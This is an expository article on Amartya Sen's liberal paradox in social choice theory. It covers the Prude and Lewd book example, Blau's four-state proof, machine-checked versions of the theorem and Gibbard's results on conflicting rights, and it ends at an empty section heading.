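# The liberal paradox: individual rights and Pareto efficiency

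## Preferences, Pareto efficiency and a right as decisive power

The liberal paradox, or the impossibility of a Paretian liberal, is a result in social choice theory, the study of how many people's preferences can be combined into one decision. It concerns a conflict between the principle that a group should never settle for an outcome when everyone in it prefers another, and the principle that people should decide some private matters for themselves. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1970) proved that no rule can satisfy both principles for every combination of preferences, even if only two people have a private matter to decide and each has only one.

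The liberal paradox grew out of a narrowing of welfare economics, the branch of economics that judges whether one arrangement is better for society than another. Utilitarian economists had compared and added up different people's gains and losses. Sen (1999) recounts in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, that Lionel Robbins and others persuaded the profession in the 1930s that comparing one person's utility with another's had no scientific basis. From the 1940s, a "new welfare economics" used only one criterion, that a change is an improvement if everyone gains from it. In a 1951 book, Kenneth Arrow asked how much further one could get using only each person's ranking of the outcomes. He proved that no rule can turn such rankings into a consistent ranking for society while meeting a few mild conditions, including the unanimity criterion and the absence of a dictator. Sen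 worked on this problem through the later 1960s, studying, for instance, which patterns of preference keep majority voting consistent. His 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* expanded on Arrow's ideas, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Tracing Amartya Sen's path from childhood during the Raj to Nobel Prize* (2021). With the liberal paradox, Sen tested Arrow's assumption that judgements about social welfare can rest on people's preferences alone. Economists call that position welfarism, and Kotaro Suzumura, in *Welfarism, Individual Rights, and Procedural Fairness*, describes the paradox as a logical conflict between a welfarist value, the Pareto principle, and a non-welfarist one, individual rights.

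### States, preferences and rules

A social state is a full description of one possible outcome for everyone concerned. It includes laws and incomes, as well as the colour of each person's walls and the position in which each person sleeps. This detail matters because it allows two states to differ in only one respect.

Each person has a preference ordering of these states, which is a complete and transitive ranking. Complete means that for any states x and y, the person prefers x, prefers y or is indifferent. Transitive means that someone who likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, likes x at least as much as z. In the usual notation, x Rᵢ y means that person i likes x at least as much as y, and x Pᵢ y means that person i strictly prefers x to y. An ordering does not record how strong a preference is, so a person who would give up a year's income to have x instead of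 y orders the pair in the same way as a person who only slightly prefers x.

A profile is a list of preference orderings, one for each person. With three states, each person has thirteen possible orderings, counting those with ties, so two people have 169 possible profiles. A rule for social choice assigns to each profile a ranking of the states for society as a whole. This ranking is written R without a subscript, with P for strict social preference. Examples of such rules are majority voting on each pair of states and copying the ranking of one fixed person.

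Unrestricted domain requires the rule to give an answer for every logically possible profile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes this as a requirement to cope with any level of pluralism in what people want. It is a natural requirement for a constitution, whose framers cannot know what later citizens will prefer. It also means that a single profile is enough to show that a rule fails, so an impossibility theorem that uses this condition does not show how often such profiles occur in practice.

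Under the weak Pareto principle, which Sen used, if everyone strictly prefers x to y, then society must not choose y when x is available. In terms of the social ranking, if x Pᵢ y for every person i, then x P y, and y is Pareto-dominated. A stronger form would also exclude y when at least one person prefers x and nobody prefers y. Because the weak form assumes less, a result that uses it is harder to avoid.

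The principle gives no guidance once people disagree. If two people divide a cake and each wants as much as possible, neither will agree to a smaller share, so no division of the whole cake dominates any other, including the division that leaves one of them with nothing. Arrow's first paper on the subject, *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), noted that economists had settled for this weaker idea of an optimum because people's welfare is hard to compare, and cited Bergson, Lange and Samuelson for the view that it could not guide policy by itself. Few economists doubted the principle in cases where everybody agrees, since there seems to be nothing left to weigh.

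### Why a cycle leaves nothing to choose

A social ranking is of use only if it picks something out. The standard illustration of how it can fail comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose that one third of a group ranks three options x, y, z in that order, another third ranks them y, z, x, and the last third z, x, y. A majority of two thirds prefers x to y. Another majority of two thirds prefers y to z, and a third prefers z to x. If society follows the majority on each pair, then

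x P y, y P z and z P x.

Now suppose all three options are available. Society ranks x strictly above y, y strictly above z, and z strictly above x, so it cannot choose any of them.

An option is best in a set if it ranks at least as high as every option in the set, and the choice set contains all the best options. In a cycle of strict preference of any length, the choice set is empty. A tie does not cause this problem. If x and y rank equally and both rank above z, the choice set contains x and y, and society may choose either.

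A social decision function is a rule whose social ranking always leaves a best option in every finite set. Geist (2009) points out in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, a set of lecture slides on Sen's paper, that this is equivalent to requiring the ranking to compare every pair of options and contain no cycle of strict preference. Arrow made the stronger demand that the social ranking be fully transitive, like a person's. For example, a ranking with x strictly above y, y strictly above z, and x level with z is not transitive, since transitivity would put x strictly above z. But x is still a best option, because it ranks at least as high as both others. Under the weaker requirement, Arrow's remaining conditions are compatible, so his impossibility result no longer holds. Sen framed his own result for social decision functions, so the liberal paradox can't be blamed on requiring full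 transitivity.

Society could keep its cyclic verdicts on x against y, y against z and z against x, and still name x the winner whenever all three are available, but only if the conditions on the rule apply to two options at a time. Geist calls this cheating. No social ranking could produce that set of choices. If the verdict for z over x means that society must not choose x from any set that contains z, then naming x the winner violates that verdict. The Pareto principle, in the form given above, already applies to larger sets in this way, and so does Sen's condition for a right.

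### Turning a right into a condition

Sen began from the familiar complaint that majority voting is illiberal. If you prefer pink walls to white, and everything else in society stays the same, you should have pink walls even if most of the community would prefer them white. The same goes for whether you sleep on your back or your belly.

A theory that contains only social states and preferences has to define the right in terms of them. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, divide this into two steps. The first sorts the features of a social state into public ones and ones that belong to somebody's private domain. The second takes two states, x and y, that differ only in a feature from one person's private domain, and makes that person's preference a constraint on what society may choose. If the person strictly prefers x to y, society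 must not choose y from any set that contains x, and if the person strictly prefers y to x, society must not choose x from any set that contains y. Someone with this power is decisive over x and y, regardless of how many other people have the opposite preference or how strongly they hold it. In terms of rankings, x Pᵢ y implies x P y, and y Pᵢ x implies y P x.

Suppose that Ana and Ben each have a room with walls that may be pink or white, and that everything else is fixed. There are four social states, written with Ana's colour first: (pink, pink), (pink, white), (white, pink) and (white, white). The states (pink, white) and (white, white) differ only in Ana's walls, so her preference between them should rule out the one she likes less. The same holds for (pink, pink) and (white, pink). These two pairs of states make up her protected sphere, the set of pairs over which she has the right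 to decide. Ben's consists of the two pairs that differ only in his walls. The states (pink, white) and (white, pink) differ in both rooms, so neither person has a right over that pair, but the Pareto principle applies to it as it does to any other.

Sen asked for much less than this. His condition of minimal liberalism requires that at least two people each be decisive over at least one pair of social states. A society would satisfy it if Ana could choose her colour only when Ben's walls were white, and Ben could choose his only when Ana's were pink, though liberals would want more freedom than that. The condition requires two people because a dictatorship could satisfy both a one-person version and the Pareto principle. A rule that copies Ana's ranking respects her rights and any preference she shares with everyone else.

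The condition does not guarantee that the matter is private. Salles and Zhang, in *Rights Revisited, and Limited*, quote the economist Peter Hammond's remark that in this setting "local dictatorship" becomes something to aim for, so long as the localities are appropriate, and they add that nothing in the basic mathematics makes them appropriate. A condition that let Ana decide on a tax and Ben decide on a war would have the same form. The condition is about liberty because we interpret the two states as differing only in something that is the person's own business. Describing each state as a combination of personal choices, as with the two rooms, brings part of that interpretation into the formal model.

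The condition also departs from welfarism. Most voting rules are neutral, meaning that if people's preferences between two options follow the same pattern as their preferences between another two, society must decide both cases alike. Suppose Ana prefers pink to white for her own room while all her neighbours prefer white, and the same people divide in the same way over the paint for the town hall. A neutral rule must choose the same colour for both. A rule that gives Ana a right over her own room must treat the two cases differently, which requires information about whose room it is as well as people's preferences.

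Sen's formulation also doesn't specify who does the painting. If an official learns that Ana prefers pink walls and has them painted pink, her right in this sense is intact. In his Nobel lecture, Sen called this the opportunity aspect of liberty, which means that people get what they would choose in their private domain. He distinguished it from the process aspect, which means that they are directly in charge of the choice. He conceded to his critics that liberty involves more than the opportunity aspect. Several of them have preferred to model rights as permitted actions.

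### Decisive power and the weak veto

Decisiveness gives a person strong power over a small set of alternatives. A weak veto over x and y gives less power. If the person holding it prefers x to y, the social ranking must not place y strictly above x, but the two may tie. Salles (2008) studied these weaker rights in *Limited Rights as Partial Veto and Sen's Impossibility Theorem*.

The difference between the two powers is easiest to see in the Pareto extension rule. It ranks x strictly above y when everyone strictly prefers x, and treats any pair on which people are not unanimous as a tie. Everyone therefore has a weak veto over every pair of states. The rule also satisfies the Pareto principle and never produces a cycle, because unanimous strict preference is transitive when individual preferences are. Rights defined as weak vetoes are thus compatible with the Pareto principle, but they give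 Ana very little. If she wants her walls pink and Ben wants them white, the two states tie because he has the same veto over the colour of her room as she does, and white walls remain as acceptable a choice for society as pink ones.

The condition on choices can be weakened in a similar way. Under decisiveness, if Ana prefers x to y, society must not choose y when x is available. Under the weak version, society may include y among its acceptable choices as long as it also includes x. Salles and Zhang argue that this is closer to the ordinary idea of a right. Suppose someone slightly prefers sleeping on her back but sometimes enjoys sleeping on her side. Decisiveness excludes the state in which she sleeps on her side, as if her own right forbade it. Under the weak condition, if she may sleep on her side, she must also be free to sleep on her back. The example does show that it is odd to treat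 a mild preference as a prohibition. Critics have replied that only one state can come about, so a choice set with two members does not settle which one it will be. Salles and Zhang answer that choice sets with several members are standard in economics, which is true but does little to protect the sleeper's preference. On the usual reading, which Pattanaik and Xu spell out, it makes no ethical difference which member of the choice set society finally takes. Society can therefore end up in a state she likes less, on a matter that was supposed to be hers, without violating the weak condition.

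The weaker power can still conflict with the Pareto principle. Salles and Zhang report that the conflict returns if the social ranking must be fully transitive, ties included, unless the two people's rights cover the same pair. For social choices, it returns without any such consistency requirement once there are four social states. The results differ because the condition on rankings concerns only x and y, whereas the condition on choices also applies to every larger set that contains them. If everyone prefers another state in a larger set to x, the Pareto principle rules out choosing x, and because society may not choose y without x, it cannot choose y either.

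## Sen's theorem and its proof

Sen's theorem is about social decision functions, which are rules that rank states so that every finite set of them contains a best option. The theorem combines three conditions, which Sen labelled U, P and L*.

- Condition U (unrestricted domain): the rule gives a social ranking for every logically possible profile.
- Condition P (the weak Pareto principle): if x Pᵢ y for every person i, then x P y.
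- Condition L* (minimal liberalism): at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of states.

Sen proved that no social decision function satisfies U, P and L*. He also considered a condition L, under which each person's preference decides the social ranking of at least one pair of alternatives. In a society of two or more people, any rule that satisfies L also satisfies L*, so no social decision function satisfies U, P and L either.

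Under U, a proof needs only one profile at which P and L* together leave society with no alternative it can choose. That profile can depend on which pairs the two people control, since L* does not specify the pairs.

### Prude, Lewd and the book

Sen's example uses a copy of D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that a British jury had cleared of obscenity ten years earlier. There is one copy and there are two possible readers, whom the literature calls Prude and Lewd. The three social states differ only in who reads it:

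- p: Prude reads the book.
- l: Lewd reads the book.
- n: nobody reads the book.

Prude would like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to its influence, so he ranks the states n, p, l. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would enjoy it even more if Prude had to read it, and he thinks it would be a waste if nobody read it, so he ranks them p, l, n.

The states n and p differ only in whether Prude reads, so a liberal would make Prude decisive over them. In the same way, Lewd should be decisive over l and n. These two rights and the Pareto principle are enough to exclude every state:

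- Prude prefers n to p, so n P p, and society must not choose p.
- Lewd prefers l to n, so l P n, and society must not choose n.
- Both prefer p to l, so p P l, and society must not choose l.

The social ranking therefore contains the cycle n P p, p P l, l P n, and the choice set is empty.

If each man decides for himself, Prude doesn't read the book and Lewd does, which is l. But both prefer p to l. Society can reach p only by having Prude read a book he would rather not read, and n only by keeping the book from Lewd. The contradiction depends on all three exclusions. Without Prude's right over n and p, society could choose p; without Lewd's right over l and n, it could choose n; and without the Pareto principle, it could choose l.

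A second copy of the book would add a state in which both men read it. The rule would still fail, because a social decision function must yield a best option in every finite set, and the set containing only p, l and n still has none. If both men ranked the new state last, unanimity would exclude it too, and the set of all four states would also have no best option.

Each man can rank the three states in six ways without ties, which makes 36 profiles. With only these two rights, just two of those profiles produce a cycle. One is Sen's example. In the other, Prude ranks l, p, n and Lewd ranks n, l, p. Prude would then rather read the book than leave it unread, Lewd would rather leave it unread than read it, and both would rather Lewd read it than Prude. Condition U requires the rule to work at every profile, so either of these is enough to make it fail. More profiles would produce cycles if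 the two men had more rights.

### The general proof

The book example fixes the two pairs of states in advance, but L* allows any pairs. The pairs assigned to the two right-holders, A and B, can share both states, one state or none.

Suppose A and B are both decisive over the same pair, x and y, and that A prefers x to y while B prefers y to x. A's right then gives x P y and B's gives y P x, which is impossible because society cannot rank each state strictly above the other. The argument uses neither the Pareto principle nor a third state. It has little to do with liberty, because giving two people full control over the same wall is a bad assignment of rights. However, Allan Gibbard later showed that rights over different matters can also conflict without the Pareto principle.

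Now suppose the pairs share one state, so that A is decisive over x and y, and B over x and z. Let A rank the states x, y, z from best to worst, and B rank them y, z, x. A prefers x to y, so A's right gives x P y. Both prefer y to z, so the Pareto principle gives y P z. B prefers z to x, so B's right gives z P x, and the three preferences form a cycle. This is the book example with n as x, p as y and l as z.

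The example of the two painted rooms belongs to the same case, because each of Ana's pairs of states shares exactly one state with each of Ben's. Suppose they have just enough rights to satisfy minimal liberalism: Ana may choose her colour when Ben's walls are white, and Ben may choose his when Ana's are pink. The shared state is (pink, white), with Ana's colour first. Suppose also that they rank the states as follows.

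| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Best | (pink, white) | (white, white) |
| Second | (white, white) | (pink, pink) |
| Third | (pink, pink) | (pink, white) |
| Worst | (white, pink) | (white, pink) |

Ben wants the rooms to match, preferably in white. Ana wants pink walls while Ben's are white, but if the rooms must match, she also prefers white. Each pair gives Ana's color first. Ana's right excludes (white, white), because she prefers (pink, white). Ben's right excludes (pink, white), because he prefers (pink, pink). Both prefer (white, white) to (pink, pink), which excludes (pink, pink), and both rank (white, pink) last, which excludes it too. All four states are therefore excluded, although neither person's tastes are especially strange.

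There remains the possibility that the two pairs have no state in common. This cannot happen with two rooms and two colours, but it can if the states also differ in some public matter, for example if A's pair belongs to a future in which the town builds a road and B's pair to one in which it does not. The mathematician Julian Blau supplied a convenient profile with two meddlers. A is decisive over x and y, B is decisive over z and w, and their rankings are

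A: w, x, y, z

B: y, z, w, x.

A prefers x to y, so A's right gives x P y. Both prefer y to z, so the Pareto principle gives y P z. B prefers z to w, so B's right gives z P w. Both prefer w to x, so the Pareto principle gives w P x. Written in order,

x P y, y P z, z P w and w P x.

Each of the four states has another strictly above it, so the choice set is again empty.

A and B are meddlers because each has a preference about what the other does within the other's protected sphere. Each ranks the two states they control next to each other in the middle, and puts the other person's two states at the top and bottom, in the opposite order to that person's ranking. Yet both prefer y to z and w to x, and these shared preferences join their rights into a loop.

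The argument still holds with more people and more states. Everyone else can have the same ranking as A, which preserves the unanimous preferences used above. Their preferences between x and y, or between z and w, cannot override those of the person who is decisive over that pair. Any further states can go at the bottom of everyone's ranking. Condition U requires the rule to handle the resulting profile, which completes the proof.

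### What the proof uses and what it does without

The proof needs each person's right in only one direction. In the book example, it uses Prude's power to leave the book unread and Lewd's power to read it, but not the reverse powers. Sen therefore proved the theorem from a weaker condition, which Geist calls super-minimal liberalism. Under this condition, one person can insist on x over y and another can insist on z over w, but neither need have the reverse power. The only restriction is that x must differ from z, and y from w.

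The reason for the restriction also explains why the theorem requires two right-holders. If a loop of social preferences came only from unanimous preferences and one person's right, every link would match that person's own preferences. Their ranking would then contain a loop, which transitivity rules out. A conflict therefore has to involve both people's rights. If Prude could only insist on n over p, and Lewd could only insist on n over l, both rights would create links starting at n. A loop visits each state once, so it could use only one of them.

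The proof also does not assume that social preference is transitive (that x P y and y P z imply x P z). Every link in the cycle comes directly from a right or from unanimity, and the proof requires only that every set of options have a best one. Only the individual rankings are assumed to be transitive, and Donald Saari has traced the cycle to the fact that conditions on separate pairs discard this information about individuals. Geist notes that U, P and L* would be compatible if the social ranking could contain cycles, as long as no two people decided the same pair.

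The theorem also holds without a social ranking. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, states it for rules that go straight from a profile to choices. Such a rule must choose at least one state from every finite set, and the Pareto principle and the two rights apply directly to its choices. At Blau's profile, the Pareto principle and the rights together exclude each of w, x, y and z when all four are available, which leaves the rule no state to choose.

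Arrow's theorem also requires the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that society's ranking of x and y must depend only on how people rank x against y. Arrow's proof uses this condition to carry conclusions from one profile to another, but Sen's proof uses a single profile and doesn't need it. Giving up independence, which offers a way out of Arrow's result, therefore does not avoid Sen's. The Borda count, for example, violates independence. It gives a state one point for each state that a person ranks below it, so moving a third state can change the difference in points between two others. At the book profile it gives three points to p, two to n and one to l, so it selects p and overrides Prude's right.

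Richer information about people's welfare does not remove the conflict either, if the conditions stay the same, because P and L* apply whenever people have certain rankings, however strongly they feel and however well off they are. Suzumura cites Sen's later remark that comparing different people's welfare is "not much of a cure" for results of this kind. Suzumura did find a way to make such comparisons help, but it restricts the exercise of rights on grounds of justice to the worst off, and so replaces L* with a weaker condition.

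### Why a weak veto is not enough

The proof depends on decisiveness, as the Pareto extension rule shows. This rule ranks x at least as high as y unless everyone strictly prefers y. It satisfies P but gives each person only a weak veto.

At the book profile, Prude and Lewd disagree about n and p and about l and n, so the rule ranks each pair as tied. They agree that p is better than l, so p P l. This is the only one of the three strict preferences in Sen's cycle that remains, and the choice set contains n and p. Society may therefore pick p, in which case Prude reads the book although he would rather not and n was available. It may also pick n, in which case Lewd goes without the book. Neither choice violates anybody's weak veto. The rule avoids the paradox, but at this profile neither man controls whether he reads the book.

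The escape also depends on requiring only a best option rather than a transitive ranking. The rule ranks n level with both p and l but puts p strictly above l, which is impossible in a transitive ranking. Suppose that the ranking had to be transitive and that both men had weak vetoes. Prude's veto would keep n at least level with p, and unanimity would put p above l, so by transitivity n would be above l. But Lewd prefers l to n, so his veto rules this out.

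### Proofs by computer

Suzumura wrote that "the logical correctness of Sen's argument is beyond any doubt", and almost anyone can follow its cycle of four states without a computer. Computer versions of the proof are still useful because they make every assumption explicit, and because a short theorem is a good test for methods intended for longer ones.

In *Some classical results in Social Choice Theory*, Gammie (2008) proved the theorem in Isabelle, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of a formal logic. Gammie took the definitions from Sen's 1970 book, and the formal theorem assumes only a social decision function with U, P and L*. It sets no minimum or maximum for the number of people or states, apart from the two people and their pairs that L* requires. The current text of the proof, in *Arrow's General Possibility Theorem* (Gammie 2026), has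 seven cases instead of three because it deals separately with each way the labels of the two pairs can coincide. Three profiles are enough for all seven cases, and the one for four distinct states is Blau's with different letters.

Gammie also verified a close relative of the Pareto extension rule, which ranks y strictly above x if everyone likes y at least as much as x and somebody likes it more. The Isabelle proof shows that, for at least two people and any finite set of at least two states, this rule satisfies P and Arrow's independence condition, has no dictator and always leaves a best option. Anyone who strictly prefers x can prevent society from ranking y strictly above it, so this rule too gives everyone a weak veto. The file therefore contains the impossibility for decisive rights and, in effect, the counterexample for weak ones.

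In 2009 the computer scientists Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin used a computer to search for rules instead of checking a known argument, and applied this method to Arrow's theorem, Sen's theorem and one other classical impossibility. Chatterjee and Sen (2014) explain the method in *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory*. A person first proves by induction that if an acceptable rule exists for a large society with many options, one also exists for some small case. A computer then establishes that the small case has no acceptable rule.

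Even small cases have too many rules to check one by one. For Arrow's theorem, with two people and three options, there are 36 profiles without ties and six possible social rankings at each, which makes 6³⁶ rules, or about 10²⁸. Tang and Lin's program built up a rule piece by piece and abandoned each attempt as soon as it broke a condition. According to Chatterjee and Sen, this takes less than a second on an ordinary processor. A small case should be enough for Sen's theorem because L* concerns two people and at most four states, and adding more people and states doesn't remove the contradiction.

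Kerber, Lange and Rowat (2018), in *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning*, describe Tang and Lin's technique as a hybrid of exhaustive computation and induction by hand. In Gammie's proof, Isabelle checked every step of a general argument, whereas Tang and Lin's program checked only the small case, and the extension to all larger societies depends on the induction. Chatterjee and Sen find such new proofs of old theorems less interesting than the new results the searches produced, and point out that the existing proofs often give more insight. That is certainly true of Sen's theorem, since the profile used in its proof shows why the conflict arises, which an exhaustive search does not.

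A search can, however, show which combinations of conditions are possible. Hayashida did this in *Mapping the SAT/UNSAT Frontier of Sen’s Liberal Paradox* for two people and four states, the smallest case with room for every overlap in Sen's proof. He proved the theorem for this case in Lean, another proof assistant. Separately, he translated the conditions into a logical formula with 6,936 true-or-false variables and used a solver to show that no values satisfy it. Lean checked the solver's record of this result.

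Hayashida then tested all 32 combinations of five conditions. A rule is possible under 30 of them. In each of the other two, removing any one of four conditions makes a rule possible, but not every removal is a satisfactory solution. One, for example, would allow society to rank x above y and y above x at the same time. The classification is not fully formally proved, because Hayashida assumes, without a proof in Lean, that the program generating the formulas translates the conditions correctly.

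In 2016 two logicians derived the theorem in a modal logic, a formal language that can express that a person prefers x to y, that x wins, or that a group could make a statement true by changing its members' rankings. One of the logic's fifteen axioms requires the rule to select exactly one winner. At a profile like Blau's, the Pareto principle and the two rights eliminate all four states, and unanimity eliminates any others, so no winner remains, which contradicts the axiom. The impossibility therefore holds for rules that select a single winner without producing a social ranking.

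The logicians worked out the proof by hand in enough detail for a program to verify, but no automated prover for their logic existed at the time. The derivation is a template that yields a separate formal proof for each fixed number of people and states, whereas Gammie's theorem covers all of them at once. The derivation's advantage is that people can read it. Translating the modal language into the simpler logic that solvers use makes the formulas far longer. With two people and three states, a two-symbol expression grows to about 900 symbols.

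## Gibbard's results: rights that conflict with one another and with unanimity

Minimal liberalism gives each of two people control over a single pair of states. The philosopher Allan Gibbard considered broader rights that let everyone decide all their own private matters, whatever others choose. He proved that these rights can conflict with one another even without the Pareto principle. He also proved that a narrower version, which never produces that conflict, is still incompatible with the Pareto principle.

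Gibbard began working on the subject as a graduate student at Harvard, in a seminar that Arrow, Sen and the philosopher John Rawls taught in 1968–69. His term paper, published 45 years later as *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014), was mainly about Arrow's theorem, but it also contained a first version of his idea about rights. He showed that the Pareto principle is incompatible with the right of two people to marry each other if they both want to. In an interview, Adler and Weymark's *Allan Gibbard* (2021), he recalled that he had probably not known of Sen's theorem when he presented the paper, and that Sen gave him one of his own papers afterwards. Gibbard published the two results on personal features in *A Pareto-consistent libertarian claim* (1974).

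### States as lists of features

Gibbard described a social state as a list (x₀, x₁, …, xₙ). The first entry covers all public matters, and each later entry xᵢ is a feature that belongs to person i, such as the colour of that person's bedroom walls. Every combination of entries is a possible state, so one person's choice never makes another's impossible. Sen's book example does not fit this description, because there is only one copy of the book and Prude and Lewd cannot both read it.

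A and B each have a room whose walls may be white (w) or yellow (y), so there are four possible states, ww, wy, yw and yy, with A's colour first. Gibbard's first condition makes each person decisive over any two states that differ only in that person's own feature. This gives A and B two pairs each, like the full protected spheres of Ana and Ben. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of people. If ten people each have a choice of two colours, each person is decisive over 512 pairs.

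Suzumura explains why it is natural to go this far. If someone may choose pink walls over white when everyone else's are yellow, it is hard to see why that person should lose the choice when everyone else's are blue, or why one person should have this freedom and another should not.

### Rights that conflict without the Pareto principle

Suppose that A wants to match B, while B wants to differ from A. They rank the states from best to worst as follows.

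A: ww, yy, yw, wy

B: yw, wy, ww, yy

Their rights then give four social preferences:

- A prefers ww to yw, so ww P yw.
- B prefers yw to yy, so yw P yy.
- A prefers yy to wy, so yy P wy.
- B prefers wy to ww, so wy P ww.

Each state has another ranked strictly above it, so the choice set is empty. If the two people could keep repainting in response to each other, they would go round this cycle forever.

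The same four states prove the result for a larger society. The set of available states can consist of just these four, with all public matters and everyone else's features held fixed. A rule must choose something from every finite set, but here Gibbard's first condition excludes all four states. Therefore, no rule can satisfy both unrestricted domain and Gibbard's first condition when two people each have at least two options.

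The proof uses only two preferences from each person, and the rest of their rankings can vary. There are 24 ways to rank four states without ties. In six of them the person prefers to match in both cases, and in another six the person prefers to differ in both cases. Either person can be the one who wants to match, so 72 of the 576 profiles without ties, or one in eight, produce the cycle.

All four preferences in the proof concern the person's own walls, so the conflict doesn't depend on counting anyone's opinion about somebody else's room. But neither person can be indifferent to the other's walls. If A were indifferent between ww and wy, and between yw and yy, then preferring ww to yw would mean preferring wy to yy, but A prefers yy to wy. According to the abstract of a later paper by Peter Hammond, on the University of Warwick's *Social Choice with Individual and Group Rights* page, society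 can respect rights over independent features when people are indifferent to how others exercise theirs, but otherwise only in rare special cases. This result holds with or without the Pareto principle.

### Critical loops and coherent rights

A diagram shows the difference between Sen's condition and Gibbard's. Each state is a point, and a line joins two points if somebody is decisive over that pair. Minimal liberalism requires only two lines, which cannot form a closed loop unless they join the same two points. The painted rooms example has four lines, which form a square whose sides belong alternately to A and B.

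Suzumura credits the economist Michael Farrell with the general concept, the critical loop. A critical loop is a list of two or more distinct states, x₁, x₂, …, xₜ, in which each state and the next form a pair in somebody's protected sphere, and so do the last and the first. These pairs must come from the spheres of at least two people. A rights assignment is coherent if it contains no critical loop. The shortest critical loop has two states and arises when two people are both decisive over the same pair.

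Both restrictions in this definition are necessary. If the states did not have to be distinct, the path from p to n to l and back through n to p in the book example would count as a loop. Sen's own assignment of rights would then be incoherent, although no preferences of Prude and Lewd could turn those two rights into a cycle. A loop that uses only one person's rights is also harmless, because that person's transitive ranking cannot contain a cycle.

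Farrell and Gibbard showed that some rule respects all of the rights at every profile if and only if the assignment of rights is coherent. If the assignment is incoherent, the rights together rule out every alternative at some profile.

To prove the first half, we take a critical loop, assign each link to one person who has a right over it, using at least two people in all, and let that person strictly prefer the link's earlier state to its later one. No one has every link, so no one's preferences form a cycle, and each person's preferences can be part of a complete ranking. Under the rights, these preferences together produce a social cycle.

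For the second half, Suzumura uses what he calls an order-extension. At a given profile, this is a complete and transitive ranking of all the states that agrees with each person's preferences over the pairs in their own protected sphere and keeps the strict ones strict. Suzumura proved that an order-extension exists at every profile if and only if the rights assignment is coherent.

When there are finitely many states and no ties, one can construct such a ranking step by step. Start from any state. If a protected preference places another state above it, move to that state and continue. This process must stop, because otherwise it would eventually return to an earlier state and complete a critical loop. Put the state where it stops at the top of the ranking, then repeat the procedure with the remaining states. A society that adopts the finished ranking respects every right.

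At the book profile, the protected preferences are n over p for Prude and l over n for Lewd. The only order-extension is l, n, p, so Lewd reads the book. At Blau's profile, the protected preferences are x over y for A and z over w for B, and Suzumura counts thirteen order-extensions, including those with ties. Each has x, z, or a tie between them at the top. But A and B both prefer w to x and y to z, so society's choice is Pareto-dominated whichever order-extension it adopts. Coherent rights are therefore compatible with one another but can still conflict with unanimity.

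Making the rights coherent also requires an arbitrary choice about which one to remove. In the painted rooms, removing any one of the four pairs is enough to break the loop. Suppose A loses the right to decide between wy and yy. At the matching profile, the three remaining rights give the ranking wy, ww, yw, yy, so society chooses wy. This is the worst of the four states for A, who would rather have yellow walls but may now choose only when B's walls are white. A's walls are just as private when B's are yellow, so privacy gives no reason for A to lose that right and keep the other.

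Gibbard has used this point against Sen's view that the liberal paradox is evidence of a defect in the Pareto principle. He told Adler and Weymark that the motivation for giving people any such rights is a general principle, which turns out to be inconsistent by itself. He therefore could not see how a conflict with rights discredits the Pareto principle, and said that he was "as puzzled as I ever was". The objection has force against rights that apply to every preference about one's own walls. It would have much less force against an equally general but consistent principle, such as the one Gibbard had found.

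### Counting only unconditional preferences

In the matching example, A wants white walls if B has white, and yellow walls if B has yellow. Gibbard's second condition protects only preferences that do not depend on what anyone else does. Let (w; z) be the state in which A's walls are white and z describes everything else, and let (y; z) be the same state with yellow walls for A. A unconditionally prefers white to yellow if A strictly prefers (w; z) to (y; z) for every possible z.

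The condition applies to any two states, x and y, that differ only in one person's feature. If that person unconditionally prefers the feature in x to the feature in y, society must not choose y when x is available. The condition excludes no states at the matching profile because neither A nor B has an unconditional preference.

Rights of this kind never conflict with one another. Suppose they did, so that a cycle of social preferences came entirely from people's unconditional preferences. At least one link would then be A's, for some person A. A's colour changes only at A's own links, because every other link changes somebody else's feature. Each change is to a colour that A unconditionally likes less, but by the end of the cycle A's colour must be back where it began. If it went from white to yellow and back, for example, A would unconditionally prefer white to yellow and also yellow to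 white. With more colours, A would have a longer cycle of strict preferences among states in which everyone else's features stay the same. This is impossible because A's ranking is transitive.

Society can therefore respect everyone's unconditional preferences at every profile, even though the full set of pairs those preferences might concern is incoherent. A critical loop in that set does not produce a cycle, because the preferences needed to complete the cycle cannot all be unconditional.

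### The wall-colour profile

Gibbard's second result is that these rights still conflict with the Pareto principle. The proof uses the following rankings.

A: ww, yw, wy, yy

B: yy, yw, wy, ww

A unconditionally prefers white walls, since ww is above yw and wy is above yy. B unconditionally prefers yellow, since yy is above yw and wy is above ww. Each would also like the other to choose the same colour, and cares more about that than about their own room. A would accept yellow walls if B's were then white, and B would accept white walls if A's were then yellow. The rights and the Pareto principle exclude every state:

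| State | What excludes it | Preferred state |
|---|---|---|
| ww | B's right | wy |
| yw | A's right, and also B's | ww for A, yy for B |
| yy | A's right | wy |
| wy | The Pareto principle | yw |

The rights by themselves leave only wy, in which both people have the colour they want on their own walls. But both prefer yw, in which both have the colour they dislike, so the Pareto principle excludes wy and no option remains. The same argument applies in a larger society if everyone else's features are fixed and the others also prefer yw to wy.

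A weaker Pareto principle considered by Suzumura doesn't resolve the conflict. It lets society choose a state that everyone likes less than another, as long as the better state is also acceptable. At this profile, the rights rule out every state except wy, so society would have to choose wy. The weaker principle would then require yw to be acceptable too, but both people's rights forbid that.

This result requires much more specific preferences than those in the matching example. With two people, two colours and no ties, both people must have unconditional preferences. Otherwise at most one person has a right, and every social preference agrees with that person's own ranking. If A wants white and B wants yellow, their rights exclude every state except wy. The Pareto principle can exclude wy only in favour of yw, because A prefers wy to yy and B prefers wy to ww. From best to worst, A must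 therefore rank the states ww, yw, wy, yy, and B must rank them yy, yw, wy, ww. The other three combinations of wanted colours give one profile each, so only four of the 576 possible profiles produce the conflict, compared with 72 for the first result.

### How the two conditions compare

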